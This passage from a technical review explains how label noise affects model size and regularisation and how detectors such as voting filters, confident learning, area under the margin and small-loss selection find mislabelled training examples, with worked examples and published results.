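where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. Noisier data therefore need a stronger penalty. In one of their examples, d is 500, σ² is 0.25 and ‖β‖² is 1, which gives λ = 125. Noise then adds at most 0.25 to the error. With 490 examples and no penalty, it would add about 14.

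They also proved that a larger model is never worse on average than a smaller one when each uses its own best penalty. The proof covers linear models that are given a random part of the input, and it requires the inputs to follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Smaller models need a stronger penalty in this setting because the effect of the input they aren't given acts as extra noise.

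Experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 gave similar results. Error fell almost steadily as the networks grew when the penalty was tuned for each size, but no single penalty was best for all sizes. The experiments added no label noise, so they do not show how well tuning removes a peak in error caused by wrong labels.

Tuning can also fail when the noise is uneven. In a constructed example, one of two features is noise-free and the other is very noisy. The noisy feature needs a strong penalty and the clean one a weak penalty, but the same setting applies to both. The best single setting does slightly worse with two training examples than with one. The charity could have the same problem if most of its wrong labels were on blurred photographs.

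### When the penalty stays the same

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that under label noise, enlarging a network without changing its other settings can make the error rise again after the second descent. They call this the final ascent.

Their theory covers a network whose first layer turns d inputs into p features using fixed random weights. Ridge regression then learns from these features. With many more examples than inputs, the effect of the noise depends on

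κ = σ²/(n/d)

which is the noise variance divided by the number of examples per input. Ten times as much data therefore offsets ten times as much noise variance. The table applies their formulas to κ = 0.64, with a weak penalty of 0.05 and a strong one of 1, both measured relative to n/d. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

| Width (p/d) | No noise, weak penalty | Noise, weak penalty | Noise, strong penalty | Noise, best penalty for each width |
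|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Without noise, wider networks are better. With noise and a fixed penalty, an intermediate width is best, and error rises beyond it. The stronger penalty makes this rise steeper because it helps intermediate widths more than very large ones. A wide network can fit the noise with small weights, so a fixed penalty restrains it less. As the width grows, the error under either penalty approaches 0.64, the same value as with no penalty. If the penalty grows with the width, as in the last column, the rise disappears. The theory therefore agrees with that of Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues.

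Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in deep networks. They trained ResNet-34 at different widths, each time on a fifth of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels corrupted. With an L2 penalty of 0.0005, the test loss followed the usual double descent. With a penalty of 0.001, it was lowest at an intermediate width. The stronger penalty often gave better results overall, so this pattern is no reason to avoid it.

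More data weakened the final ascent. At 60% noise, it appeared when the networks trained on a twentieth of CIFAR-10 but not on a fifth. On the full dataset at 40% noise, it appeared with class-dependent errors but not with symmetric ones. Adding the early-learning penalty of Liu and colleagues made it appear with symmetric errors too.

They also varied density, the share of weights that training can change, by removing weights at random before training. On CIFAR-10, keeping all the weights worked best at 20% noise, while an intermediate density worked best at 40%. In their theory, keeping half the weights has the same effect as doubling the penalty. In real networks, adjusting the density gave a lower loss than adjusting the penalty, and the best results came from wide networks with few trainable weights. Most of these results are for test loss, which also penalises overconfidence, so the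 size with the best accuracy may differ.

### Training only part of a network

Capacity also depends on how many weights training can change. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations*, give an upper bound on the excess error under symmetric noise. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, it is

A√(V/n)/(1 − ρK/(K − 1)) + B/√M

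where V is the capacity, n the number of examples, K the number of classes, M the number of hidden units, and A and B are constants. The first term is the error from having a limited sample, and the second comes from patterns that the model cannot represent. A larger model reduces the second term but increases the first. Noise multiplies only the first, by 1.3 at a noise rate of 20% with ten classes and by 9 at 80%. Above some noise rate, the smaller model therefore has the better bound. But the actual errors can be far below these bounds, which also don't predict the second descent.

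Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had already learned features from unlabelled pictures. They either trained the whole network on noisy labels or froze the features and trained only a linear classifier. Freezing helped at high rates of symmetric noise but hurt at low rates and when the errors depended on the class or the picture. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that freezing DINOv2's features helped with the worst human labels, perhaps because those features were much better.

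Cheng and colleagues then looked for a compromise that keeps the whole network trainable. For each pair of pictures, their regulariser compares the distance between the pictures' features, which are learned without labels, with the distance between the network's predictions, and penalises any mismatch. If a mislabelled fox looks like other foxes, the regulariser penalises the network for giving it a very different prediction.

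On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, this raised accuracy at the end of training from 32.8% to 65.1%. The best accuracy at any point in training rose less, from 61.3% to 69.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from preventing accuracy from falling late in training. On the worst human labels, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 88.7%. On Clothing1M, it rose from 70.9% to 73.5%, but 2.1 of those 2.6 points came from balancing the number of examples in each class.

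Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common way to adapt language models, updates only a small set of weights. One version, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, compared parameter-efficient fine-tuning with training all the weights of BERT. They used SST-5, which grades the sentiment of sentences, and BANKING77, which sorts customers' questions into 77 categories. The late figures are averages over the last few epochs.

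| Dataset and noise | All weights, best | All weights, late | LoRA, best | LoRA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 60% symmetric | 47.9% | 35.5% | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| SST-5, 60% instance-dependent | 44.8% | 38.9% | 44.2% | 39.8% |
| BANKING77, 60% symmetric | 78.2% | 58.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| BANKING77, 40% class-dependent | 66.9% | 54.6% | 64.5% | 61.8% |

Under symmetric noise, LoRA memorised fewer wrong labels than full training did and lost much less accuracy late in training. On SST-5, however, the two methods had almost the same best accuracy, so LoRA would have helped little if training had stopped at the right moment. Under instance-dependent noise, even LoRA's late advantage nearly disappeared.

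LoRA also learned less from the correct labels when wrong ones were present. Its training loss on correctly labelled examples stayed well above the level it reached when trained on those examples alone. The wrong labels were interfering, since LoRA did as well as full training when all the data was clean (53.6% against 53.4% on SST-5).

Kim and colleagues reduced this interference by estimating how likely each label was to be correct and letting doubtful examples bypass most of the trainable parts. With 60% symmetric noise on SST-5, this raised LoRA's accuracy late in training from 46.1% to 48.9% and its best accuracy from 48.2% to 50.0%. In a test with a related method, letting examples bypass these parts at random, with a probability proportional to the doubt about their labels, worked better than excluding every suspect example.

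### Smaller models and faulty test labels

Smaller models have also overtaken larger ones when researchers corrected the labels used for testing. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for errors in ten widely used datasets. They compared each example's label with the class probabilities from a model that had not trained on that example. They estimated how many labels were wrong and flagged that many examples, starting with those where the model most clearly preferred another class. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets, and chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label alone.

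The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors, which put the average error rate at no less than 3.3%. In ImageNet's validation set, they confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the images. Experts also found errors in 16% of a sample of unflagged images, so the full rate may be close to 20%.

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 existing networks on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which most workers agreed on the suggested replacement label. ResNet-18 matched the fewest original labels (6.5%) but the most corrected ones (82.4%). NASNet, a much larger network, matched the most original labels (19.6%) but ranked 29th on the corrected ones (66.3%). Correcting the labels left the ranking on the whole validation set essentially unchanged, because these images make up only about 3% of it. The researchers removed correctly labelled images to raise that share, and estimated that ResNet-18 would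 overtake the larger ResNet-50 if it reached 9%.

All these networks had trained on ImageNet's original labels, and the researchers did not retrain them on cleaner or noisier ones. So although the result shows that faulty test labels can favour the wrong model, it does not show that small models learn better from faulty training labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks may reproduce annotators' systematic mistakes more closely, but they could not separate this from other causes, such as years of tuning against the faulty validation labels.

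Size also doesn't fully explain the rankings. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, two simple networks, came last on the corrected labels, and two versions of ResNet-50 came 2nd and 28th. Northcutt and colleagues had used a ResNet-50 to flag the images and suggest the corrections, which may have favoured networks with similar predictions. They saw the same trend on CIFAR-10, but had only 18 corrected images there.

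### When a larger model is the better choice

Large models can resist label noise better than small ones, even when every part of them memorises. Belkin and colleagues cite earlier work on random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In that work, forests of fully grown trees, each able to fit every training label, resisted noise better than forests of shallow trees. Each tree is wrong in slightly different places, so averaging cancels much of the error. In Liu and Lu's arithmetic experiments, larger networks also did better on new sums once they were big enough to fit all the labels.

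A low average error can hide errors around individual mislabelled pictures. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that small networks fit mostly the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. The largest networks confidently predict the wrong label in the area around each mislabelled picture, even though their overall error is lower than that of networks near the size at which error peaks.

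Enlarging a model is most likely to help when there are plenty of examples for the amount of noise, the errors are close to symmetric, and each size gets its own penalty rather than one carried over from a smaller model. Otherwise, an intermediate size can be better. The riskiest choice is a model just large enough to fit every label, trained to the end with little regularisation. A simple two-class network reaches that size at roughly one weight per example, or about 50,000 weights for the charity. In deep networks, the critical size also depends on the noise rate, augmentation and training time, so the charity would have to try several sizes and tune the penalty for each.

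## How does filtering find mislabelled examples?

A filter has no true labels to check against, so it uses a model trained on the noisy data. It flags examples whose given labels disagree with the model's predictions, or which the model fits late or poorly. This works only if the model responds differently to right and wrong labels. Filtering therefore usually relies on regularisation to keep the model from memorising the wrong ones, even when people treat filtering and regularisation as rival defences.

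### Four parts of a detector

George and colleagues surveyed detectors published between 1972 and 2023 and found that most have the same four parts. A base model trains on the noisy data. A probe reads a quantity from the model for each example, such as the loss or the predicted class. Many detectors repeat this reading with several models or at several points in one model's training. The last part combines each example's readings into a single score, which is used to rank the examples by how suspect they are.

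| Detector | Base model | Quantity read | Repetition | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting filter | Several kinds of classifier | Whether the prediction matches the label | One reading per kind of classifier | Majority or unanimous vote |
| Confident learning | Any classifier that outputs probabilities | Probability of each class | None needed | Comparison with a threshold for each class |
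| Area under the margin | Deep network | Lead of the labelled class over its closest rival | Every epoch | Average |
| Small-loss selection | Deep network | Loss | None | None |

A detector's parts are interchangeable. For example, George and colleagues also applied the area under the margin to boosted decision trees, measuring the margin as the model grew. With any combination, someone still has to decide how many of the highest-ranked examples to treat as mislabelled.

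### Voting filters

In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) let several classifiers vote on each label. They divided the training set into four parts, trained a decision tree, a single-nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier on three of the parts, and had each model classify the fourth. They repeated this for each part, so every example received three predictions from classifiers that had not trained on it. A majority filter discards an example if at least two predictions contradict its label, while a consensus filter discards it only if all three do.

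Suppose each of the three classifiers gets 20% of the charity's animals wrong, whether or not the animals are labelled correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. With two classes, a classifier that is wrong about an animal disagrees with a correct label and agrees with an incorrect one. At least two of the three are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. All three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, and at least one is wrong with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

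| Filter | Correct examples discarded (of 40,000) | Wrong labels kept (of 10,000) | Noise rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5.9% |
| Majority of three | 4,160 | 1,040 | 2.8% |
| Consensus of three | 320 | 4,880 | 11.0% |

The consensus filter discards few correctly labelled examples but misses almost half of the mislabelled ones. Brodley and Friedl therefore recommend it when data are scarce, and the majority filter when data are plentiful.

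Real classifiers do not make mistakes independently, because some examples, such as blurred photographs, are hard for all of them. If they all make the same mistakes, a vote is no better than a single classifier. Smith and Martinez (2014), in *Becoming More Robust to Label Noise with Classifier Diversity*, tried to reduce this problem by grouping 20 learning algorithms by how often their predictions differed and taking one from each of nine groups. Across 54 datasets, filters built from this mix improved accuracy more than filters that ignored diversity. But letting the nine classifiers vote on new examples also beat standard ways of handling noise, whereas Brodley and Friedl, with three classifiers, had found filtering more accurate than an ensemble vote.

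Brodley and Friedl tested the filters on five datasets, adding errors between classes that are easy to confuse. One dataset contained a year of satellite readings for 3,398 places on Earth, each labelled by land cover. With 14% of the labels wrong, the majority filter raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 76.5% to 85.0%, close to the 87.3% it reached without added errors. A decision tree improved from 75.9% to 83.5%. They had already regularised the tree somewhat by pruning its poorly supported branches, but they used the same pruning setting at every noise rate. A tree tuned for noisy labels might have gained less from the filter.

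### Confident learning

Comparing a model's top prediction with the label works badly when the model is more confident about some classes than others. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) therefore gives each class its own threshold. It first uses cross-validation to get class probabilities for each example from a model that has not trained on it. The threshold for "fox", for example, is the average probability of "fox" among the photographs with that label. An example counts as a member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the method assigns it to the most probable of those classes.

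In this example, the threshold for "fox" is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.20)/4 = 0.65, and the threshold for "badger" is (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.15)/4 = 0.50.

| Photograph | Label | Probability of fox | Probability of badger | Threshold reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fox | 0.90 | 0.10 | Fox | Keep |
| B | Fox | 0.80 | 0.20 | Fox | Keep |
| C | Fox | 0.70 | 0.30 | Fox | Keep |
| D | Fox | 0.20 | 0.80 | Badger | Flag |
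| E | Badger | 0.20 | 0.80 | Badger | Keep |
| F | Badger | 0.40 | 0.60 | Badger | Keep |
| G | Badger | 0.55 | 0.45 | Neither | Keep |
| H | Badger | 0.85 | 0.15 | Fox | Flag |

A filter that relied on the top prediction would also flag G. Confident learning does not flag it because the model assigns neither animal a high enough probability.

The method also estimates how many labels are wrong. One of the four photographs labelled "fox" seems to show a badger. Of the three photographs labelled "badger" that reached a threshold, one seems to show a fox, which scales up to 1.33 out of four when G, the fourth, is included. The estimated noise rate is therefore 2.33/8, or 29%. A variant called prune by class uses these estimates to decide how many examples to remove from each class, and first removes those whose own label has the lowest probability. The final model then gives extra weight to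 classes that have lost many examples.

Class thresholds can find errors even when most examples of a class are mislabelled. Suppose there are equal numbers of foxes and badgers, and the volunteers label 60% of foxes as badgers and 5% of badgers as foxes. A model that has learned these frequencies gives every fox a probability of 0.4 for "fox" and 0.6 for "badger". A filter that relied on the model's top prediction would therefore discard the correctly labelled foxes and keep the mislabelled ones. The class thresholds are 0.36 for "fox" and 0.81 for "badger". Every fox reaches the "fox" threshold but not the "badger" one, so confident learning flags the foxes labelled "badger". But they pass the "fox" threshold by only 0.04, so small errors in the probabilities could leave them unflagged.

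Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds exactly the wrong labels if the model's errors never move a probability across its threshold, even if the probabilities are otherwise inaccurate. They assume that each label is more common on its own class than on any other, and that the noise depends only on the class, so the proof does not cover volunteers who mislabel mainly blurred photographs.

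Many of the examples the method flags have acceptable labels, including about half of those flagged in Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's search for wrong test labels. Some flagged examples also reveal a problem with the categories. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles.

### The area under the margin

Both of these detectors analyse a model after training. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) monitor a network during training. At each epoch they compute an example's margin, which is the network's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. They then average these margins over training to get the area under the margin.

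Suppose an image of a fox labelled "badger" has margins of −2, −3, −2, 0.5 and 2 over five epochs. By the end the network has memorised the wrong label, but the average margin is still −0.9. A correctly labelled fox with margins of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5 averages 3.6. The average still distinguishes the two images because it includes the epochs before memorisation.

To choose the cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues deliberately mislabel some of the data. The charity could move a random sample of its photographs into an invented third class, such as "owl". All of these labels are wrong, so their average margins show what margins to expect from wrong labels in this network. The usual cut-off is the 99th percentile of the "owl" margins, and the filter discards any remaining photograph whose average margin falls below it. A second run, with different photographs in the invented class, scores the ones that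 were labelled "owl" in the first.

This assumes that real errors resemble the invented ones, as George and colleagues point out. If the volunteers often call blurred foxes badgers, the network may learn that pattern. The mislabelled foxes would then have higher margins than the random "owls", and the filter could miss them.

The cut-off also does not limit how many correct examples the filter removes. Talukdar, Dagar and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem when they tried the method on text in *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets*. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on SST-2, which labels phrases from film reviews as positive or negative, and CoLA, which labels sentences as grammatical or not. With the 99th-percentile cut-off, filtering consistently gave worse results than using all the data. Stricter cut-offs, which removed fewer examples,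 did better.

When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the SST-2 labels, the filter caught about 60% to 65% of the errors but also removed many correct examples. Filtering raised accuracy from 85.4% to 85.9% with 20% of the labels flipped, and from 82.7% to 84.3% with 40% flipped. These figures come from a single run. There was also little accuracy to recover, since the model scored about 88% before the researchers added any errors.

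Talukdar and colleagues suggest that text is harder because sentences with different labels often look alike. For example, CoLA contains a group of sentences about a boy playing the piano loudly that share most of their words, though only some are grammatical. The model seemed to rely on the shared words and favour one label for the whole group, so correctly labelled examples with the other label had low margins. They noticed this while reading the data and did not measure how common it was.

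### Small-loss selection during training

The loss is a simpler signal than the margin. If a network assigns a photograph a probability of 90% for "fox" and 10% for "badger", its cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 when the label is "fox" and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 when the label is "badger". Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest losses.

*Co-teaching* (2018) describes a version with two networks that start from different random weights. In each batch, each network selects the photographs with the smallest losses and passes them to the other network, which trains only on those. If 20% are discarded, each network trains on about 102 photographs from a batch of 128. A photograph left out in one epoch stays in the dataset and can be selected in the next. The method uses two networks because a network that chose its own examples would tend to reinforce its early mistakes.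 The charity would have to estimate the noise rate to choose what share to discard.

Unusual but correctly labelled examples also have large losses. In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) instead score each example by when the network learns its given label, which they define as the first epoch by which the network has predicted that label several times in a row. They ranked 45,000 training examples from CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise by each measure. Of the 15,000 most suspect examples, 76% were mislabelled when ranked by loss and 96% when ranked by learning time.

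### Drop, relabel or keep the picture

The simplest response to a flagged example is to drop it. With only two classes, flipping the label is just as easy, but it requires a more accurate detector. The single classifier in the table of voting filters flags 8,000 wrong labels and 8,000 correct ones. Dropping all 16,000 lowers the noise rate from 20% to 5.9%. Flipping them fixes the 8,000 wrong labels but makes 8,000 correct ones wrong, so the noise rate stays at 20%. With the majority filter, flipping would lower it to 10.4%.

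On SST-2, Talukdar and colleagues compared relabelling the suspected examples with dropping them. With 40% of the labels flipped, relabelling gave an accuracy of 86.0%, against 84.3% for dropping. With 20% flipped, the two did about equally well. With more than two classes, relabelling also needs a prediction or an expert to supply the new label.

Discarding only the label keeps the picture in use without requiring complete trust in a new label. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) combines this with small-loss selection. It fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses of all training examples, one for low losses and one for high losses. Suppose 80% of the charity's photographs have losses centred on 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the rest have losses centred on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A photograph with a loss of 0.5 has a 99% chance of belonging to the low-loss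 group. At 0.8 the chance is about 50%, and at 1.0 it is 2%. Unlike co-teaching, *DivideMix* does not need the user to specify the noise rate, because fitting the mixture also gives an estimate of how many examples belong to each group.

Examples that probably belong to the low-loss group keep their labels, although the method adjusts a label towards the network's predictions when the label is in doubt. The other examples lose their labels, and two networks jointly predict new ones. Training then continues on both groups with a modified form of MixMatch, the semi-supervised method that Kang and colleagues added to their three routine regularisers. As in co-teaching, each network uses the other's division of the data. Both networks redo the division every epoch.

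DivideMix substantially outperformed earlier methods on several standard datasets. It combines a detector, two networks, guessed labels and blended images, so its overall accuracy does not show how much of the improvement comes from identifying wrong labels.

### Why detectors need regularisation

A network that has memorised its training set predicts every given label, including the wrong ones, with a small loss and a positive margin, so most detectors would miss the mislabelled examples. Averaging the loss or margin over epochs reduces this problem, much as early stopping does. Small-loss selection interrupts memorisation by withholding suspect examples from training.

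Cross-validation prevents a model from memorising the label it is checking, but not the labels of similar examples. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, the animals are cleanly separated and one label in five is wrong at random. A filter that compares each label with that of the nearest other photograph discards 8,000 correct examples and keeps 2,000 wrong labels, as does the single classifier in the table. A filter that takes a vote among the 15 nearest photographs discards about 170 correct examples and keeps about 40 wrong labels.

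The second filter is better only because its base model is better regularised. But that base model could also classify new animals with 99.6% accuracy without any filtering. Filtering therefore helps most when the final model is less robust than the model used to detect the errors. One of the earliest detectors, from 1972, used a vote among three neighbours to clean the data for a classifier that used only one. If both stages use the same well-regularised model, filtering may add little.

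George and colleagues found a similar connection in their experiments, where detectors usually worked better on datasets that their base model could classify well.

### How many errors do detectors miss?

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, October 2025) compared detectors in 17 combinations of dataset and noise, ten with pictures and seven with tables of measurements. The researchers tuned each base model's learning rate, weight penalty and training time on noisy validation labels, since these are usually the only ones available. Each detector then flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, so every error it missed meant one correct example was flagged instead. The researchers measured the share of wrong labels each detector missed. At a noise rate of 20%, random guessing would miss 80% of them.

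The table includes a new combination proposed by Pickler and colleagues, which averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin from the logarithms of those averages. In the class-dependent cases, each class could be mislabelled as only one other class.

| Dataset and noise | Loss at last epoch | Area under the margin | Margin of averaged probabilities | Confident learning (prune by class) |
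|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 9.0% | 7.1% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% class-dependent | 13.3% | 8.3% | 6.1% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% class-dependent | 49.3% | 22.2% | 17.7% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels (40%) | 15.8% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 16.5% |
| Clothing1M (38%) | 32.3% | 29.1% | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| Food-101N (19%) | 43.8% | 37.7% | 35.1% | 44.7% |
| Human activity sensors, 20% symmetric | 33.9% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 25.6% |

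No detector was best everywhere, but the margin of averaged probabilities was usually close to the best. Detection was much harder on most of the real errors than on symmetric noise. On Clothing1M, even the margin missed 28% of the wrong labels. Removing every picture it flagged would lower the noise rate from 38% to about 18%, but would also discard correctly labelled pictures amounting to 11% of the data.

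On the human activity data, detection depended heavily on preventing memorisation. The network had memorised many wrong labels by its last epoch, so the loss at that point missed a third of them. The average loss over all epochs missed only 5.5%. Pickler and colleagues also used a tenth of the training examples, for which they knew which labels were wrong, to choose a better epoch for reading the loss. This reduced the share missed to 3.9%, so stopping at the right epoch was enough to avoid most of the misses.

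Cross-validation helped less than expected. On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, the area under the margin missed 18.7% of the errors with cross-validation and 8.3% without it. Pickler and colleagues suggest that this is because each model has less data to learn from, and because scores from different models may not be comparable. Cross-validation did help on the human activity data when the detector used only the last epoch, because the network had memorised so much, but averaging over epochs worked better.

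The comparison fixed the number of suspects, which confident learning normally sets itself. The margin of averaged probabilities also missed fewer errors when both methods flagged the number that confident learning had set. The learning-time score from *Late Stopping* did poorly too, missing 19% of the errors on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. This tested only the score, not the full method, which repeats training several times and removes a few suspects each time.

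The benchmark measures only detection, and a detector that misses fewer errors does not always produce a better final model, because some examples affect the model more than others. The benchmark also contains no text data and leaves out detectors that use features from large pre-trained networks.

### Calibrating the base model

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives each of a set of photographs a 70% chance of showing a fox, about 70% of them should show one. Many models are underconfident about rare classes, so a detector that uses their probabilities may flag labels in those classes as wrong even when they are correct.

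*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether correcting a classifier's probabilities helps to find mislabelled examples. It used 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by imperfect automatic rules, such as marking every film review that contains "pleasant" as positive. The detectors, all using linear classifiers, were the area under the margin, small-loss selection, a version of confident learning's probability score, and a vote among models trained on different samples of the data. The researchers adjusted the probabilities on a separate calibration set before the detectors used them. One method, isotonic regression, replaces each probability with the frequency observed at that level, without changing the order of the probabilities.

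The researchers then removed the examples suspected of being mislabelled, trained a new classifier and measured its loss on clean test data. Calibration with isotonic regression reduced this loss for the area under the margin on 15 of the 19 datasets and increased it on one. For small-loss selection, it reduced the loss on 14 datasets and increased it on three. The improvement was statistically significant for all four detectors.

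The gain varied widely between datasets. On a set of Amazon reviews, the final classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 67% both without filtering and with filtering by the uncalibrated area under the margin. Calibration raised it to 85%, just below the 86% that a perfect filter would have achieved. On a dataset about tennis, accuracy was 88% with every method and without filtering.

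Calibration also stopped the detectors from removing a disproportionate share of examples from rare classes. In a collection of text messages, about 90% of which were legitimate, the five messages ranked most suspect by the uncalibrated margin were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages that the automatic rules had labelled as legitimate.

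A few dozen calibration examples with checked labels were enough to improve the detectors, and a few hundred gave most of the benefit. When the calibration labels were as faulty as the training labels, calibration made little difference to the detectors' performance.

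## How much can removing wrong labels gain in theory?

Real detectors miss some wrong labels and discard some correct ones, so their results do not show how much a perfect filter would help. A short calculation gives the gain from any filter, perfect or imperfect, for the averaging classifier, which many linear models become under a strong weight penalty.

### What noisy data are worth

We again consider the two round clouds of photographs in p-dimensional space, with the foxes centred at v and the badgers at −v. We assume that each cloud has a spread of 1 in every direction, and that neither the labelling errors nor the filter's removals depend on what a photograph looks like.

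The averaging classifier multiplies each input by its label, +1 or −1, and adds up the results. A correctly labelled photograph contributes v plus its own quirks, and a mislabelled one contributes −v plus its own quirks. With c correct and m wrong labels, the sum is

(c − m)v + the quirks of all c + m photographs

The quirks are random and partly cancel, so their total in any direction has a typical size of √(c + m). The classifier's accuracy depends on the ratio (c − m)/√(c + m). For N photographs with correct labels, this ratio is N/√N, or √N. Setting the two equal gives

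N = (c − m)²/(c + m)

A noisy dataset is worth a smaller number of clean examples. In the charity's collection of 50,000 photographs, the 10,000 wrong labels cancel 10,000 of the 40,000 correct ones, leaving a net 30,000, but all 50,000 photographs add quirks. The collection is therefore worth 30,000²/50,000 = 18,000 clean photographs. A perfect filter would raise this to 40,000 by removing every mislabelled photograph.

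In general, n examples with noise rate ρ are worth n(1 − 2ρ)² without filtering and n(1 − ρ) after perfect filtering.

| Noise rate | Worth without filtering | Worth after a perfect filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.92n | 0.98n | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 0.81n | 0.95n | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.64n | 0.90n | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 0.36n | 0.80n | 2.2 times |
| 30% | 0.16n | 0.70n | 4.4 times |
| 40% | 0.04n | 0.60n | 15 times |

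The factor (1 − 2ρ)² also appears outside averaging. Symmetric noise reduces the relative signal strength used by Zhu and colleagues to 1 − 2ρ, and their error bound then grows as if the sample size had been multiplied by (1 − 2ρ)².

In *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024) worked out the accuracy of ridge regression on labels of +1 and −1 for the same two clouds, with random label errors and an imperfect filter. As the penalty grows without limit, their formula gives the same worth, (c − m)²/(c + m).

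### When an imperfect filter pays

At 20% noise, a filter that catches 60% of the wrong labels and discards 10% of the correct examples leaves 0.72n correct examples and 0.08n wrong ones. Together these are worth 0.64²n/0.80 = 0.51n correct examples, which is less than the 0.80n from a perfect filter but well above the 0.36n from the unfiltered data.

At 2% noise, a filter that catches half of the wrong labels and discards 10% of the correct examples lowers the data's worth from 0.92n to 0.85n, because it removes nearly ten correct examples for each wrong one.

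Calculus gives the break-even point. Discarding a small batch of suspects pays if more than

(1 + 2ρ)/4

of them are mislabelled, which is 35% at 20% noise and 26% at 2%. A filter can therefore help even when most of the examples it removes are correct. In the two cases above, the shares of mislabelled suspects are 60% and 9%.

Reweighting suspect examples is safer than discarding them. If a group of examples has noise rate q, its best weight is proportional to 1 − 2q, and the data are worth the sum of each group's size times (1 − 2q)². At 2% noise, the examples the filter flags should get about 83% of the weight of the others. The data are then worth 0.924n, slightly more than the 0.922n without a filter. With the right weights, a detector can never lower the worth in this model, but choosing them requires a good estimate of how often the detector is right.

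When the training data contain as many wrong labels as correct ones (c = m), they are useless for training. Without a filter, this happens at a noise rate of 50%. A filter that keeps 80% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones raises that threshold to 73%. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) proves that, with unlimited data, accuracy drops abruptly from perfect to worse than chance as noise passes the threshold. El Firdoussi and colleagues showed that the change is gradual when the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions.

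They also simulated filters while fine-tuning a language model to give safe answers. They combined 5,000 human preferences with up to 35,000 synthetic ones, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 10% or 50% of the synthetic pairs. With a filter that kept 90% of the correct pairs and 20% of the swapped ones, safety improved steadily as they added data. With a filter that kept half of each, safety fell markedly and recovered only with large amounts of synthetic data. The second filter is no better than discarding pairs at random. By the formula, at 10% noise it halves the worth of the data from 0.64n to 0.32n, whereas the first filter raises it to 0.75n.

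### Why tuning the penalty does not recover the loss

Label noise harms the averaging classifier by making the direction of its weights less accurate, and a stronger penalty changes only their length.

In this model, a weaker penalty changes the direction for the worse. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier finding that, for two Gaussian clouds of equal size, the best L2 penalty is infinite at every sample size, with either the squared loss or the hinge loss of the support vector machine. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) gives error bounds that agree with this when the data meet a balance condition. Under that condition, a stronger penalty always helps, and averaging does better than both ridge regression and fitting every label exactly. The best-tuned model here is therefore the averaging classifier, and its effective sample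 size is still only n(1 − 2ρ)².

Wrong labels strengthen the case for a large penalty. El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed that symmetric noise at rate ρ multiplies the average score of a ridge classifier by 1 − 2ρ but does not reduce the variation in the score that comes from having a finite sample. A strong penalty keeps that variation small relative to the average score. Akhtiamov and Ghane (2023), in *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification*, studied two clouds of points with some labels wrong and more dimensions than examples, and proved that a ridge penalty always lowers the classification error in this setting. Tuning the penalty can therefore greatly improve on not regularising at all, but it cannot restore the signal that wrong labels have cancelled.

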